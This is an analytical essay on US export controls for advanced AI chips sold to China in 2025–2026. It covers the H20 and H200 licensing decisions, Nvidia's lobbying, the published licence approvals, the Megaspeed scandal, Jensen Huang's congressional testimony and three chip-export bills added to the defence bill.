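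The same administration could have made the dependence argument in April, when it stopped the sales. Trade relations changed more between then and the reversal. China had begun requiring licences for exports of rare-earth magnets, and some foreign car factories were running short. Washington responded in late May by cutting off chip-design software and other goods, then restored the software in early July after Beijing agreed to release more rare earths. Lutnick said the H20 was part of the same deal as the magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in its talks with Beijing. Huang had also met Trump a few days before the reversal, so the timing is not enough to fully separate his influence from China's.

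In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump made the futility claim, calling the H20 obsolete and saying China already had something like it under another name. This was hard to reconcile with Lutnick's hope of getting China addicted to American technology. The fee was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging for licence applications. Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

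Trade talks also determined what happened to another export control that autumn, and hardly anyone argued that the control was futile. In September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, which made it harder to escape the controls by setting up a new firm. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in October. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

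### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

Congress tried to limit chip sales without deciding whether either claim was true. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, could want Americans served first even if he accepted that China would get chips somewhere. The act would also have cost Nvidia little as long as American customers were waiting to buy the same products.

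The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Microsoft, which would have been among the first customers served, supported it. Nvidia said that no American customer faced a shortage because of China, and Huang called the measure "detrimental" to the United States.

Negotiators dropped the rule, which would have put American chip buyers first, from the final bill that December. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support, and Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Nvidia doesn't seem to have won the argument, though, because the rule would hardly have mattered if Americans really were getting all the chips they wanted.

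### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to "approved customers in China". He added that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). He said the policy would protect national security and support American jobs, and that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits.

The futility claim seems to have mattered more in the H200 decision than in any earlier one. Bloomberg reported at the time that officials thought the H200 carried less risk because Huawei already sold systems with comparable performance. They also expected Huawei could make a few million of its 910C chips in 2026. By Epoch AI's later estimate of about 430,000, that forecast was several times too high.

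Within days of the announcement, Sacks, one of the main supporters of selling to China, said the country appeared to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. This is close to the first premise of the lost-market claim. The administration went ahead with the sales, although they couldn't make China dependent for long if Sacks was right.

Under the January 2026 rule, applicants had to show that American customers had enough supply, and exports of each product to China could not exceed half the amount sold in the United States. Together with the customer screening and independent testing described earlier, these conditions limited how much compute the policy could add and who could have it, but did nothing to keep customers with Nvidia.

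Collecting the 25% as a tariff avoids the legal objections to an export tax. If companies had sold every chip approved by May at the H200's $27,000 price, the tariff would have raised about $5.9 billion. Although that is a large sum for Nvidia's customers, it is very little for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year, so revenue probably didn't motivate Trump as much as it helped him present the decision as a good deal.

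Lobbying is harder to dismiss. Eastland and Ford say in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the decision followed an intense effort by Huang. Freedom Bunker, a weaker source, reports that in January Nvidia's general counsel told officials drafting the terms that he had met Trump and Huang and that "He wants this to go fast." Nvidia also gave $25 million towards the White House ballroom. This doesn't prove that a donation bought a licence, but it shows that Nvidia had much better access than most people with views on export controls.

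By permitting a chip one generation behind the best, the administration had more or less returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

### What the licensing records show

Export licences are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 law to publish the records for these chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million of them to China between December and May. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about 26%, through 21 applications.

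This table combines the committee's totals with the company figures in Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| DiDi | about 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Others | about 358,000 |

The chips Washington approved in about five months would have given China at least as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from the entire 2026 production of Huawei, the country's leading supplier. If officials had believed their own forecast of several million 910Cs, the same approvals would have looked much less significant.

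The Commerce Department approved sales to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are now on a Pentagon list of companies that it says help China's military. According to Eastland and Ford, Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but the Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, after the approvals. That is less damning than some accounts, which imply that the Commerce Department knowingly approved sales to four listed companies. The department still had at least some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February before withdrawing the list.

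The applications also named two little-known firms, Maginfra and New Matrix. Mast says both are fake companies used for smuggling, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. Selling to ByteDance might keep thousands of programmers on CUDA, but front companies employ no programmers, so if Mast is right, the approvals failed even by the administration's own reasoning.

In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appeared earlier, said the approvals raised doubts about "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and the licences set strict conditions and limited volumes.

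According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), none of the chips had shipped by May. Deliveries later in the year were small, mainly because Beijing was holding most of the chips back.

### November 2026

On November 16 the Commerce Department announced the rule requiring licences for large rentals of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and it took effect three days later. The rule also requires manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to get a licence to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. They can no longer rely on a designer's own assurance that its chip falls below the limits. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that both manufacturers paused some shipments while they waited for licences, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent B300s.

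People who think controls are futile often point to such loopholes. Officials agreed that Chinese companies could replace the chips they can't import by renting others abroad, but they chose to restrict the rentals as well rather than drop the import restriction. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

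By then a scandal at Nvidia had changed the politics. On October 29 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of diverting chips to China. China denies the allegations about the executive, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive, but told Congress that he had never believed she was a spy or given her sensitive information.

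Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China while he was away. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. The board said it didn't intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him on November 23 after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. WKYU reports that Trump later wrote that the country had "almost had a complete Market Collapse". Trump's concern about Nvidia's value had little to do with Chinese sales, which were a small part of the company's business.

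It isn't clear how much the scandal affected the rental rule. The announcement came 18 days after the New York Times report, which is very little time to write such a complicated rule. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that others in the administration wanted the department to act. The scandal may have sped up the rule or weakened resistance to it. On November 23, the day of Huang's return, the department also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

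Moolenaar wanted to know whether the Megaspeed executive had influenced Nvidia's "philosophy" and, through it, export policy. Huang testified that he met her at the end of 2023. More than six months before that, he had told the Financial Times that China would build its own chips, and Nvidia had an interest in selling to China even earlier. The merits of his argument don't depend on who encouraged him to make it.

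### Huang's testimony

Huang made his fullest recent case for selling to China on December 1, in a closed-door statement to members and staff of several House committees. CBS News published the text as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Huang said America must not repeat its mistake with 5G and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", and that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. He also accepted that some sales should stay illegal: "Access to advanced technology carries risks, and national security must set the boundaries."

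This is more careful than what Huang told Patel in April. A person could agree that America should compete within limits set by national security and still support a ban on the H200, because the disagreement is about where to set the limits. Huang didn't say which chips he would withhold.

Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later was shorter. He kept the principle that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but left out Huawei, 5G and the warning about ceding leadership. Much of the new material described Nvidia's plans to prevent smuggling. He may have thought senators angry about chips reaching China were unlikely to be persuaded that more should go there.

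Senators mostly attacked Huang's motives. When Huang warned against shielding Chinese chipmakers, Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether anyone had suggested to him that the Megaspeed executive might have links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said no. Gallego accused him of selling out the country to keep Nvidia's share price high. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to justify sales to China. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. None of these remarks addresses whether Huawei gains when Nvidia leaves, a question that Huang's motives don't settle.

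Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked why Nvidia had sold so many chips to Megaspeed when American companies wanted the same ones. Huang replied that America "doesn't represent 100% of the world's computing market", according to Decoding Fox News. That explains why a company wants customers in many countries, but not what the United States gains when a scarce chip goes to a foreign customer instead of an American one.

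Huang had just told senators that America should get the best chips first. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act, a bill meant to put Americans first, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall calling the bill detrimental and didn't know its details.

### Three bills in the defence package

On the day of the hearing, Scott agreed to let three bills on chip exports go into the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. The AI Overwatch Act concerns sales and rentals of chips, the Chip Security Act concerns smuggling, and the MATCH Act concerns the machines China needs to make its own chips.

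The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-quality chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues say an updated version would make it permanent. Congress had not published the final text, so they may have been describing different drafts.

The 18-month and permanent versions of the ban imply different arguments. An 18-month ban makes sense if the next few years are critical and the policy should be reviewed afterwards. A permanent ban is closer to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. Unless officials could change the definition of an advanced chip, a permanent ban would also become stricter each year while China's own chips improved. Both versions contradict the futility claim. Neither, as described, would ban the H200, so the current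 policy of selling older chips case by case could continue. Trump already opposes selling Blackwells, so the act would mainly stop him, or a later president, from trading them away.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The bill addresses the part of the futility claim that relies on smuggling. Tracking wouldn't stop a smuggler from moving a server, but officials might find out in weeks instead of years and cut off the customer. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's location software. This weakens the feasibility objection, although a tracking system still has to work against people trying to deceive it.

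The MATCH Act would restrict the sale to China of more chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. It addresses the most important part of the futility claim, that China will make the chips itself. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply the controls abroad on American authority. This reverses the old foreign-availability procedure, under which Washington had to lift its own control if negotiations failed.

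Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that controls on chipmaking machines were crucial and said of the American lead, "That lead is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", The Korea Times reports.

The three bills therefore deal mainly with substitution. Their sponsors hardly need the lost-market claim, although Nvidia has made it easier to use by telling investors to expect no revenue from China. None of the bills addresses Huang's other argument, that restrictions speed up Chinese industry. The MATCH Act comes closest because it restricts chipmaking equipment, but it could also help Chinese companies that make such equipment.

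The bills had unusually broad support. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both backed adding chip restrictions to the package. The scandal clearly helped. Many of the same arguments had been available a year earlier, but Nvidia and the White House still got a milder measure removed from the same annual bill.

As of December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had not published the final defence bill but expected to do so within days. Congress has passed an annual defence bill for more than half a century, so the three measures are likely to become law if they stay in the text. Whether or not they do, Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's handling of chip exports.
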